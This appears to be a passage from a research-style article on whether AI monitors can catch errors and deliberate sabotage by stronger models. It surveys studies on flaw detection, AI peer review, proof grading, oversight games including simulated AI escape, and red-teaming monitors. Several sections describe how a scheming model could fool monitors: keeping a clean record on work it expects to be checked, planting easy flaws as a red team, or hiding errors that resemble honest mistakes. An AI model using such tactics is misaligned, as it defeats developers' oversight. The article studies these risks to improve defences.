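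But all four versions missed 271 problems that people had raised, and 77 of these concerned interpretation. Some involved a likelihood curve, which shows how well a model fits the data for each possible value of an unknown quantity. If the curve is flat, all the values fit about equally well, so the data can't determine the quantity. The agents could check that a project's curve was computed correctly, but not whether the conclusion drawn from its flatness was right.

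Three of the four versions had a specialist checklist. The checklist changed which problems those versions found, but all four matched only 32% to 36% of the problems people had raised, with no statistically detectable difference between them. AI agents also did the matching, and the researchers judged about 7% of the matches they checked to be wrong.

### Errors that specialists have marked

To measure how often a monitor catches errors like these, a tester needs flawed work in which specialists have already located the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides several collections of such work. The medical one began with 319 exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians assessed each of GPT-4's long answers without seeing the official answer, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers excluded 97 questions from their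 results because neither clinician chose the official answer.

Another collection has 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted a wrong solution to each. Specialists, most with doctorates, then revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler. They aimed to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet, so these errors resemble sabotage more closely than those in the other collections.

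For law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, at least two specialists reviewed every sentence in a set of model-written arguments, and they often disagreed. In surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479. Some of those 479 may contain real errors that the other reviewer missed, while the objections to others may be matters of judgement.

Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for a later version. The table shows how often the best model identified the actual error in flawed work.

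| Collection | Best model | Comparison | Who or what set the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% | Majority of three clinicians |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% | One expert |
| Graduate science | 69.1% | 78.5% | The model o3, given the correct solution |
| Mathematics and related fields | 87.4% | 90.5% | The model o3, given the correct solution |

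The clinician's 34.4% partly reflects how hard the questions were. The clinicians who helped build the collection chose the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. A developer who sends a difficult medical question to a single doctor may therefore not get a reliable verdict.

The science comparison resembles a reference test in that o3 was given the correct solution. It located the first error more often than the best model did without the solution, although the margins of error overlap. Its answers still differed from the specialists' in about a fifth of cases.

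A trusted monitor would probably resemble the weaker models more than the best one. GPT-4o judged whether a science solution was flawed about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but it was worse at identifying the error. A monitor like that may reject flawed work for the wrong reason, and the author can then answer the mistaken objection and leave the flaw in place. The percentages in the table leave out false alarms, and all eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

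### Automatic reviews of scientific papers

Parts of scientific publishing already rely on AI reviewers. The AAAI-26 conference used them on all 22,977 main-track submissions, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether flaws in a paper's logic affect automatic reviews. They had a model produce 391 flawed versions of 133 papers on AI and language processing. One version changed a claim to beat certain earlier methods into a claim to beat all existing models. They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British instead of American spelling.

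Twelve reviewing systems then reviewed the papers. If a system noticed the flaws, its reviews of the flawed versions should have contained more comments on soundness, less praise and lower scores. Dycke and Gurevych found no significant difference between flawed and harmless versions on any of these measures, for any system. When they ran the analysis on artificial reviews that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, it easily detected the difference, so it could have picked up a strong reaction in the real reviews.

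These misses aren't good evidence of a knowledge gap, because a reader could find most of the flaws by comparing one part of a paper with another. An average can also obscure a few catches. *ProReviewer* (2026) counted how often reviews of 115 of the flawed papers mentioned the flaw. The rate was 27% for its own system and 15% to 21% for three others. In some of the misses, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

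Kim and colleagues' results were much more favourable. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A criticism counted as fully positive if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of the criticisms from an agent running GPT-5.2 met that standard, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

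The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues rated the criticisms that reviewers made, while Dycke and Gurevych looked for the effect of a flaw they had planted. A reviewer that made five excellent criticisms would get top ratings from the scientists even if it missed a planted flaw. GPT-5.2 is also newer than the models Dycke and Gurevych tested, and it could read the papers' code and search the web.

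Kim and colleagues also measured what share of the good human criticisms AI reviewers raised themselves. It ranged from 14% to 39% across 12 models. This share is also an imperfect catch rate, because people reviewing the same paper raise different problems too, and one human reviewer covered only about 26% of another's criticisms. The AI reviewers were also limited to five criticisms each. When GPT-5.4 could make 15, its share rose from 27% to 42%.

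Lack of specialist knowledge caused false alarms too. The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. One reviewer objected that a particle physics paper hadn't published everything needed to reproduce its analysis. A specialist explained that CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect researchers to release it.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Some errors misreported what a cited paper had found. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of these citation errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. The researchers think the models know the machine-learning literature better, although more of the errors in that field were also easy to spot with general knowledge.

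A system that had to open the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. A Claude Code agent could have opened them but never did, and it caught 27%. Two small open models trained to review papers caught less than 3% of all the errors in either field, which is a poor sign for developers hoping to use a small model as the monitor. When most of the larger systems reviewed the unaltered papers, fewer than 10% of their objections were clearly false. That is a share of objections, whereas a false-alarm rate is usually the share of sound papers flagged.

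Omissions are again the hardest flaws to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A reader would notice that it was gone only if they knew that psychologists expect it. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and didn't measure false alarms, so the figures are approximate.

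### How a novice can judge an expert

A monitor without the specialist knowledge faces much the same problem as a layperson deciding which doctor to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. It discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are less useful if the expert may be deceiving the novice.

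A novice often can't assess the premises of an expert's argument. Goldman suggests that the novice may still learn something from which expert answers objections better. But a capable deceiver may answer objections very well, so a monitor shouldn't give this skill much weight. It can still rely on what it can check itself, such as whether a cited paper contains the figure attributed to it. A debate between experts may reveal more points the monitor can check.

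Agreement from other experts helps only if they would have disagreed had the claim been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their support adds nothing. If the author is a scheming model, copies of it may likewise support a claim that is false. Different models can also share the same errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched about six times as often as those from two people. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from a human specialist who reached the conclusion without seeing the author's reasoning.

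Degrees and professional certificates are appraisals by qualified people, and the nearest equivalent for a model is its test scores. All of these show ability, which a saboteur also has. A high score in medicine suggests that a model is less likely to get a dose wrong by accident, but it is almost no evidence that the model won't do so deliberately.

A scheming model would hide its interests, so a developer can't rely on asking about them the way a patient can ask whether a drug company pays their doctor. Evidence of a harmful aim is still a good reason to distrust a model, but a lack of such evidence is only weakly reassuring. The developer can at least consider which tasks a scheming model would most want to sabotage, and send those to a human specialist.

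Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. However, a deceiver that knows which of its claims people will later check can build a perfect record on those and still use the rest for sabotage.

A track record is much better evidence if the author can't tell which work will be checked. Suppose it sabotages 1% of its work, and specialists later examine a random sample of 300 pieces. The chance that the sample contains no sabotage is

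0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The specialists also have to recognise the sabotage, and they may not, because both clinicians often missed the official answer to the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*.

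## How catch rates fall as the author grows stronger

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a developer might hope that a weak monitor can keep up with a strong author. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The author's ability makes no difference in such cases, because a wrong answer is equally easy to catch whoever proposes it.

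### What makes an answer easy to check

Zhou and colleagues, who measured how well models check each other's answers, mention factoring and a technique from optimisation as favourable cases. Suppose a baker has 10 eggs and 8 kilograms of flour. A cake takes two eggs and one kilogram of flour, and a pie takes one egg and two kilograms. The author claims that the baker can make at most six items, with four cakes and two pies. The monitor can easily confirm that this plan fits the supplies, but it might have to try many other plans to be sure that none is better. The author can make that search unnecessary with a short argument. If each egg and each kilogram of flour counts as one unit, every cake or pie uses three units, and the baker has 18, so nobody could make more than six.

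Mathematicians call such an argument a certificate. It has to be short enough for the monitor to check in full, and the monitor has to be able to follow it. A monitor that can't multiply can't use 89 and 97 as a certificate. The certificate also has to settle the question the developer cares about. A thousand correct invoices, for example, don't prove that the billing program will get the next one right.

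Most work that a monitor reviews comes without a short proof that it is correct or flawed. A single failing input would prove a program wrong, but the monitor has to find that input itself, which was harder for the models in REFUTE than writing a correct program. There is usually no equally short proof that a program has no flaws.

Recent models do well when they are given a specific item to judge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 on judging whether single items were acceptable and on listing all the acceptable ones. In one set of tasks, both scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower. Both models also had a large gap on code. They answered without extended reasoning, and allowing it closed the gap on tasks where they could follow a rule step by step. A monitor's review is probably more like listing than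 judging, because the monitor has to think of ways the work might be wrong before it can judge any of them.

### Looking for one flaw in a long proof

One false claim can invalidate a long argument that has no other errors. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every later step of a proof may follow correctly from the false one. A monitor that only checks whether each step follows from the last could therefore find almost nothing wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges gave some false derivations nearly perfect scores.

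Length also makes false alarms harder to avoid. Suppose a monitor examines a proof of 200 steps and wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps. If these mistakes are independent, the share of sound proofs it flags is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

To bring that share down to 5%, the monitor could object to only about one sound step in 3,900. It would have to ignore its milder doubts, and a subtle flaw may cause only a mild doubt.

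Checking each step carefully can still work well. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary model checkers with an agent that examined proofs step by step and had to confirm any flaw it reported. The agent found the flaws in all ten invalid proofs, which the ordinary checkers had missed. It also accepted eight of the 11 valid proofs. The other three relied on unstated conventions, so some of the agent's false alarms came from missing specialist knowledge. Ten proofs are too few to establish a catch rate near 100%, because an agent that caught 75% of such flaws would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

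### The same monitor with fifteen authors

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows most directly what happens when the author improves and the monitor doesn't. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models without seeing the answer key. The errors were unintentional, since each author was trying to answer correctly.

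One of the checkers, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every author had got wrong at least once, so the strong author's errors didn't come from a harder set of problems. Nearly every checker showed the same trend in all three subjects.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to differences in the mistakes that weaker and stronger authors make. In one problem, the task was to find the probability that two people, each choosing one of the first six primes at random, choose numbers with an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer, and a reader could see the contradiction without knowing the correct probability (13/18).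 A stronger author is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong result.

To test this explanation on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing conclusions. Stronger authors made fewer of these surface errors. A monitor that relies on them could seem competent with a weak author and then miss most of a strong author's errors, even though its own knowledge hasn't changed.

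Shared errors may explain part of the fall too, because a strong author's wrong answer may be the one the checker would have given. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. The checkers in the study by Zhou and colleagues also accepted more of the correct answers from strong authors. Some of the fall may therefore occur because checkers are more willing to accept any well-written answer, which a developer could partly offset by lowering the threshold for flagging.

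A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more honest errors get through. Suppose a weak author gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. With catch rates of 68% and 17%, the monitor accepts about 13 wrong answers from the weak author and 8 from the strong one. The strong author is still the better choice if it is honest. But a saboteur chooses how often to be wrong, so a strong author's low rate of honest mistakes doesn't protect against sabotage.

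### Whether a better monitor solves the problem

Using a more capable monitor helped little on hard problems. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both checked answers with about 70% accuracy, measured as the average of the catch rate and the share of correct answers accepted. On hard problems in the other two subjects, more capable monitors were hardly better at checking answers.

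Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the author models grew stronger, because both checkers caught fewer errors. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest author, both caught less than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

Checkers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict still did worse on answers from stronger authors, as did the larger Qwen3-235B. The trend persisted when the researchers told the checker to solve the problem first or to go through the answer step by step. A current monitor would catch many of the errors these older models missed, but its author would be newer too, and the fall in catch rate depends on the difference in ability between the two.

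A developer can sometimes do better by choosing a weaker author. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points because GPT-4o removed more of the smaller model's mistakes.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical treatment of repeated checking that builds partly on the results of Zhou and colleagues, recommends testing a checker on errors made by the author it will check. Because catch rates fall as authors grow stronger, a rate measured on last year's author is likely to be too high for this year's.

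Even the current author's errors may change during training. If a developer rewards work that the monitor accepts, the author may learn to make the errors the monitor misses, without intending to deceive. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on such training, suggests that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate this problem, but notes that nobody has measured the effect directly.

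### Oversight as a contest

Engels and colleagues studied deliberate opposition rather than honest mistakes. They told one model to defeat oversight and another to stop the first, and predicted which would win from their Elo ratings in those roles.

To predict how these ratings change as models improve, they relate the rating E in a particular game to general ability g:

- E = E₁ if g is at or below g₁
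- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g lies between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

Each extra point of general ability between g₁ and g₂ adds α points to the game rating, while changes outside that range have no effect. The researchers measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

If the overseer and its opponent have different values of α, an equal gain in general ability favours the one with the higher α. Suppose α is 0.5 for the overseer and 1 for the opponent, and the two start with equal game ratings. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer's game rating rises by 200 and the opponent's by 400, so the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%.

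Engels and colleagues tested four games. The table's last column gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the strongest opponent is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of general ability on the ratings | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer's rises, debaters' stay flat | 51.7% |
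| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Both rise, overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program with a planted flaw | Opponent's rises much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer's rises, opponent's stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, because a judge that picked a side at random would be right about half the time. The estimates for the other games are much lower, but a random player almost never wins those.

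These estimates allow oversight to proceed in successive steps. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Whether splitting oversight into steps helps depends on which side has the advantage when both have the same general ability. Suppose α is 1 for both sides, the final opponent is 800 points ahead in general ability, and the game gives the overseer a head start of 400 points. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, the overseer wins each step 76% of the time and all four 33% of the time. Eight steps succeed only 27% of the time because there are more chances to fail. Without the head start, one step succeeds 1.0% of the time and two steps only 0.8%.

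The calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be. For example, all the overseers may share a blind spot. The researchers tested only single steps, and their estimates for the chain assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

The 10.0% for Backdoor Code isn't a catch rate either, because the overseer also won when the opponent failed to make a working flaw. Stronger opponents did better mainly because they failed less often at this. They were no more likely to get a working flaw past the overseer.

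Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that honest errors did become harder to catch as the author grew stronger. One possible reason is that a strong model's honest mistakes are those it still makes when trying to reason correctly, whereas these opponents had to invent a flaw on request. Engels and colleagues report that many of the planted flaws were obvious to people. The result is mildly reassuring about the models they tested, but more capable saboteurs might choose flaws that resemble a strong model's honest mistakes.

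### Evidence that cheap review works

Reviewing code can take much less computation than writing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained to examine code changes. The reviewer can read the whole project and run the code. The researchers tested it on issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It caught a large share of the severe issues even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mainly reduced false alarms.

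The reviewer was also useful in practice. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

But the author and the reviewer were the same underlying model, so this is evidence that a reviewer can work with less computation, not with less knowledge. With less computation, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. And the test contained only issues that had already been found, so it left out any flaws that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed.

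OpenAI deliberately gave up some catches to avoid false alarms, since programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to report an issue only if this is worthwhile on average:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

Suppose checking a report takes an hour, and the trust lost through a false alarm is as bad as losing another hour. A bug that would waste ten hours is then worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 18% sure of it. For sabotage that would waste 1,000 hours, 0.2% is enough. A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs may therefore not report suspicions that a developer worried about sabotage would want to know about.

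*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a weaker model can do the checking. It compared four small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at checking model-written proofs for olympiad problems (hard competition problems for school students). The average of the catch rate and the share of sound proofs accepted ranged from 76.6% for the weakest model to 87.7% for the best. Most of the difference came from missed flaws, as the small models missed 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs but had almost the same false-alarm rate.

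Many of these misses apparently had little to do with missing knowledge. Sometimes a checker repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, or supplied a missing argument and then treated the proof as complete. The researchers searched for prompts that would prevent this, such as one that asked the checker to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. Across 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 errors at least once. Qwen3.5-35B found only 90, so some of its misses may reflect a lack of knowledge or skill.

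The prompts also caused many false alarms, up to 37% for a single prompt. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set, with which the model reads each proof 12 times and accepts it if at least eight readings find it correct. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about as good as the frontier models. Such a vote is a sensible compromise for honest errors, which these proofs contained. But a saboteur could benefit from it, because a proof would still pass if only four of the 12 readings noticed its flaw.

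*The Oversight Gap* (2026) also suggests that capability is sometimes the wrong explanation for a miss. Nine models performed close to chance on a monitoring task on which a 20-line program could get the best possible score. More capable models were not detectably better, though with so few models the study could have missed a moderate effect. Once told what to compare, the same models scored 99.7% to 100%. But a developer can give such an instruction only if it already knows what kind of flaw to look for.

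### Errors planted in olympiad proofs

Models from 2026 still have difficulty grading proofs with planted errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. People added subtle errors, such as using a lemma without justifying it, to produce 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Models graded each solution from 0 to 7, and the researchers compared these grades with experts' grades using a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements.

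Without a correct solution or marking scheme, no model scored above 0.53. With both, the best model scored below 0.70, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Even with the correct solution, three of the four models reported in most detail were too generous, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average, and the fourth was 0.7 points too strict.

These scores measure agreement on grades, so they can't be converted into catch rates or compared directly with the results of Naik and colleagues. A model might notice an error but deduct too few points for it. The people who planted the errors also aimed to produce solutions that deserved particular grades, whereas a saboteur would look for the error the monitor was most likely to accept.

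Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions to the same six problems. Models' agreement with the correct grades was about 0.07 lower on the human-made set than on this one, so a developer that tests a monitor only on model-made errors may overestimate the monitor. Training on model-made errors raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the correct solution and marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, its score rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, still close to chance.

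## Planted flaws in tests and suspected ones in real work

The olympiad results of Ospanov and colleagues suggest that how well a monitor does in a test depends partly on who planted the flaws. A developer who wants to know how a monitor would do against a capable saboteur therefore needs a red team, meaning people or models who play the adversary to test a defence.

### Designing the test

The developer first decides which harm counts. For the billing program, that harm could be a customer paying the wrong amount. Without such a rule, the monitor might get credit for catching a misspelt comment that no saboteur would have reason to plant.

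The red team also has to be at least as capable as the author whose sabotage the developer fears, because a weaker one may often fail to make a working flaw, as in the contests of Engels and colleagues. A model that may be scheming is also a questionable red team, since it could plant easy flaws on purpose to make the monitor look better than it is. The developer can compare the flaws it plants with those planted by human specialists. If the monitor catches the model's flaws far more often, the model either can't make subtler ones or is choosing not to.

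Somebody outside the red team then confirms that each flaw causes the harm. Software engineers have faced the problem of harmless changes since the 1970s in mutation testing, a way of measuring how thorough a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program with one small change in each, then runs the tests on every copy. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of more than ten items. If the tool changes "more than ten" to "at least ten" and all the tests still pass, nobody has tested an order of exactly ten. But if it changes "more than ten" to "at least 11", the program does the same as before, because orders contain whole numbers of items. No test could detect that change, and a monitor would be right to accept it. A tester who counts such changes as flaws will underestimate the monitor's catch rate.

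Mutation testing can produce thousands of planted flaws with little effort, but most of them resemble small accidental mistakes. Engineers who rely on it assume that tests which catch nearly all small errors will also catch most complicated ones. That assumption is good enough when programmers are honest, but a saboteur would look for complicated errors that the tests miss.

In a test, the monitor should review sound work and honest mistakes as well as planted flaws. The tester needs the sound work to measure the monitor's false-alarm rate, and the honest mistakes to tell whether sabotage is harder to catch than an ordinary error of the same kind.

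The tester then reports a separate catch rate for each kind of flaw, at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance, because an overall average can hide a kind that the monitor often misses. The test also needs a fair number of flaws of each kind. A monitor that catches all 20 flaws of one kind may still have a true catch rate of only 86%, because at that rate it would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

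### A competition with 63 planted flaws

DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ran a large public test of this sort, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. In the final, automated systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for planted security flaws and tried to repair them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers built the challenge.

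Experts made most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old flaws without copying them, so that a language model couldn't succeed by remembering a published case. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, for instance by crashing. The organisers also sent out 13 alarm reports, five of them false, for the systems to judge.

The penalty for wrong submissions was small, with a system that was wrong half the time on a challenge losing 6% of its score for that challenge. The penalties still dropped Theori's system from second place to third, because it sent bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges.

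According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the catch rate 77%. The systems' finds did not change, so the rate rose nine points only because the organisers corrected their list.

The 86% also depends on how hard the flaws were. To find out, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard method that uses no language model and feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs. In laboratory conditions, this alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The organisers apparently meant some of the C flaws to be easy to find, because they wanted to test how well the systems repaired them.

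Some of the misses had nothing to do with knowledge. One project took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems, and both scored little afterwards. Other misses suggest a limit on what the systems could work out. None of them found either of two flaws in the program curl that an input could reach only through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling. Zhang and colleagues think the language models' small errors added up over those steps. A tester who wants to know what a monitor can recognise has to separate these two kinds of miss, which often couldn't be done from the competition's logs.

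### Estimating how many real flaws remain

Testers can also use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones a program contains, a method called error seeding. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of the marked fish turns up in the next catch.

Suppose a tester plants 50 flaws in a program, and a reviewer finds 40 of them along with 8 real ones. If the reviewer finds real flaws as easily as planted ones, those 8 are 80% of the total:

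estimated real flaws = 8 / (40/50) = 10.

Two real flaws would then remain. This estimate is somewhat uncertain, because a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws would by chance find eight or fewer of 13 real ones about one time in ten.

The estimate can be much further off if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to find some of the real flaws. Suppose the program contains another 20 real flaws that all depend on a fact the reviewer doesn't know, and none of the planted flaws depends on that fact. The reviewer still finds 40 planted flaws and 8 real ones, so the estimate is still 10, although the program has 30 real flaws. Planting 5,000 more flaws of the same kinds wouldn't reveal the other 20.

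DARPA's competition gives a real example. Besides the 54 planted flaws, the systems found 18 real ones that the organisers hadn't put there. Error seeding would then give

18 / (54/63) = 21

real flaws in all, which leaves only three undiscovered in about 54 million lines of code. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues make that estimate, and it is hard to believe. The planted flaws were probably much easier to find, because the organisers had put 30 of the 63 into particular batches of new code and pointed the systems to those batches. The real flaws were also of a different mix. Two thirds of them were in Java programs, compared with little more than a third of the planted ones.

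Any reported catch rate applies only to the kinds of flaw that the tester thought of and knew how to plant. This matters most for the worst-case catch rate, because a tester who shares the monitor's blind spot won't plant a flaw there. Including red-team members from different specialties makes a shared blind spot less likely. A developer can also record the real flaws found after a monitor accepted them. If many are of kinds that the test didn't include, the measured catch rate was probably too high.

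### Critics trained on inserted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted flaws for training as well as testing. OpenAI paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then rated models' criticisms of the altered code. With the descriptions, they knew which bug to look for, and they agreed with each other more often than when rating criticisms of unaltered code.

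OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticisms of code. It caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. Critic models trained only on unaltered code did much worse than CriticGPT.

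But the inserted bugs weren't typical of ChatGPT's own mistakes. For a second test, the researchers used bugs that people had noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary answers, which were less severe and easier for people to catch. Relative to ChatGPT, the basic version of CriticGPT did better on the inserted bugs than on these natural ones, because it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training on planted flaws can therefore give a monitor a new blind spot, and a developer who tests it only on similar planted flaws will see it improve and miss the blind spot.

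OpenAI recovered much of the loss by having the critic write several versions of each review and choosing among them with a score that rewarded additional comments. Reviews with more comments also reported more bugs that didn't exist. In a separate experiment on difficult competition problems, an early critic didn't significantly help people tell correct programs from faulty ones.

OpenAI also had the critic examine answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who checked the answer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Without the critic, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time, although this figure wasn't limited to answers the critic had objected to. A tester who uses previously approved work as sound examples will probably count some real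 flaws the critic finds as false alarms, so someone should recheck a sample of those alarms.

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant bugs that more closely resemble natural mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the 2024 critics influenced the methods behind OpenAI's later code reviewer but suited only simpler tasks. They also recommend separate checkers for training and for everyday review. False alarms are more acceptable from a checker that grades a model during training than from an everyday reviewer, and the training checker may have extra information about the task. In a later project, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox.

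### Whether a flaw was deliberate

A tester knows which flaws are deliberate, but in real work a flaw that depends on rare knowledge also looks like an honest mistake, because most people who make it lack that knowledge. An inspector who learns that copper and steel screws shouldn't be used together, and then finds them together in a deck, still doesn't know whether the builder was dishonest.

Suppose one author in 10,000 is a saboteur who leaves such a flaw in every piece of work, and honest authors leave one in 1% of theirs. If a million authors each submit one piece, 100 saboteurs and about 10,000 honest authors will leave the flaw. The chance that an author who left it is a saboteur is therefore

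100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

If all of these authors submit a second piece, the 100 saboteurs leave the flaw again, but only about 100 of the honest authors do. An author with two flawed pieces therefore has a 50% chance of being a saboteur. A third flawed piece would raise that chance to about 99%.

This calculation assumes that an honest author who has made the mistake once is no more likely than anyone else to make it again. That is often false for people. A builder who doesn't know about the corrosion will use the wrong screws on every deck. A model's honest mistakes repeat too, because its knowledge usually stays the same from one task to the next. If honest authors who have left the flaw once leave it again 90% of the time, 9,000 of them leave it in the second piece, and the chance of sabotage rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

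Finding the flaw in the work of ten copies of a model doesn't help either, because the copies have the same gaps in their knowledge and probably the same aims. The starting figure is also harder to justify for a model. An insurer could count how many builders in 10,000 turn out to be dishonest, but nobody has a record of 10,000 comparable models.

The developer will usually learn more from where the flaws occur than from how many there are. If rounding errors come from a gap in the model's knowledge of Python, they should appear wherever rounding matters. If the model rounds correctly in almost all its programs but wrongly in those that bill one customer, a knowledge gap is no longer a good explanation. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as code copied from the same old file into all of that customer's programs.

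A strong model that can explain the rounding rule correctly will probably make the mistake less often than other authors. If its honest error rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance that a single flaw is sabotage is about 9%. But models often fail to use facts they know, so the developer should measure how often the model makes this mistake in ordinary work rather than infer the rate from its answers to questions.

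A 1% chance of sabotage is far too low to justify accusing a person, but it may justify searching the author's other work for the same flaw, which the developer would have to fix whether or not it was deliberate.

### Unexplained numbers in two cryptographic standards

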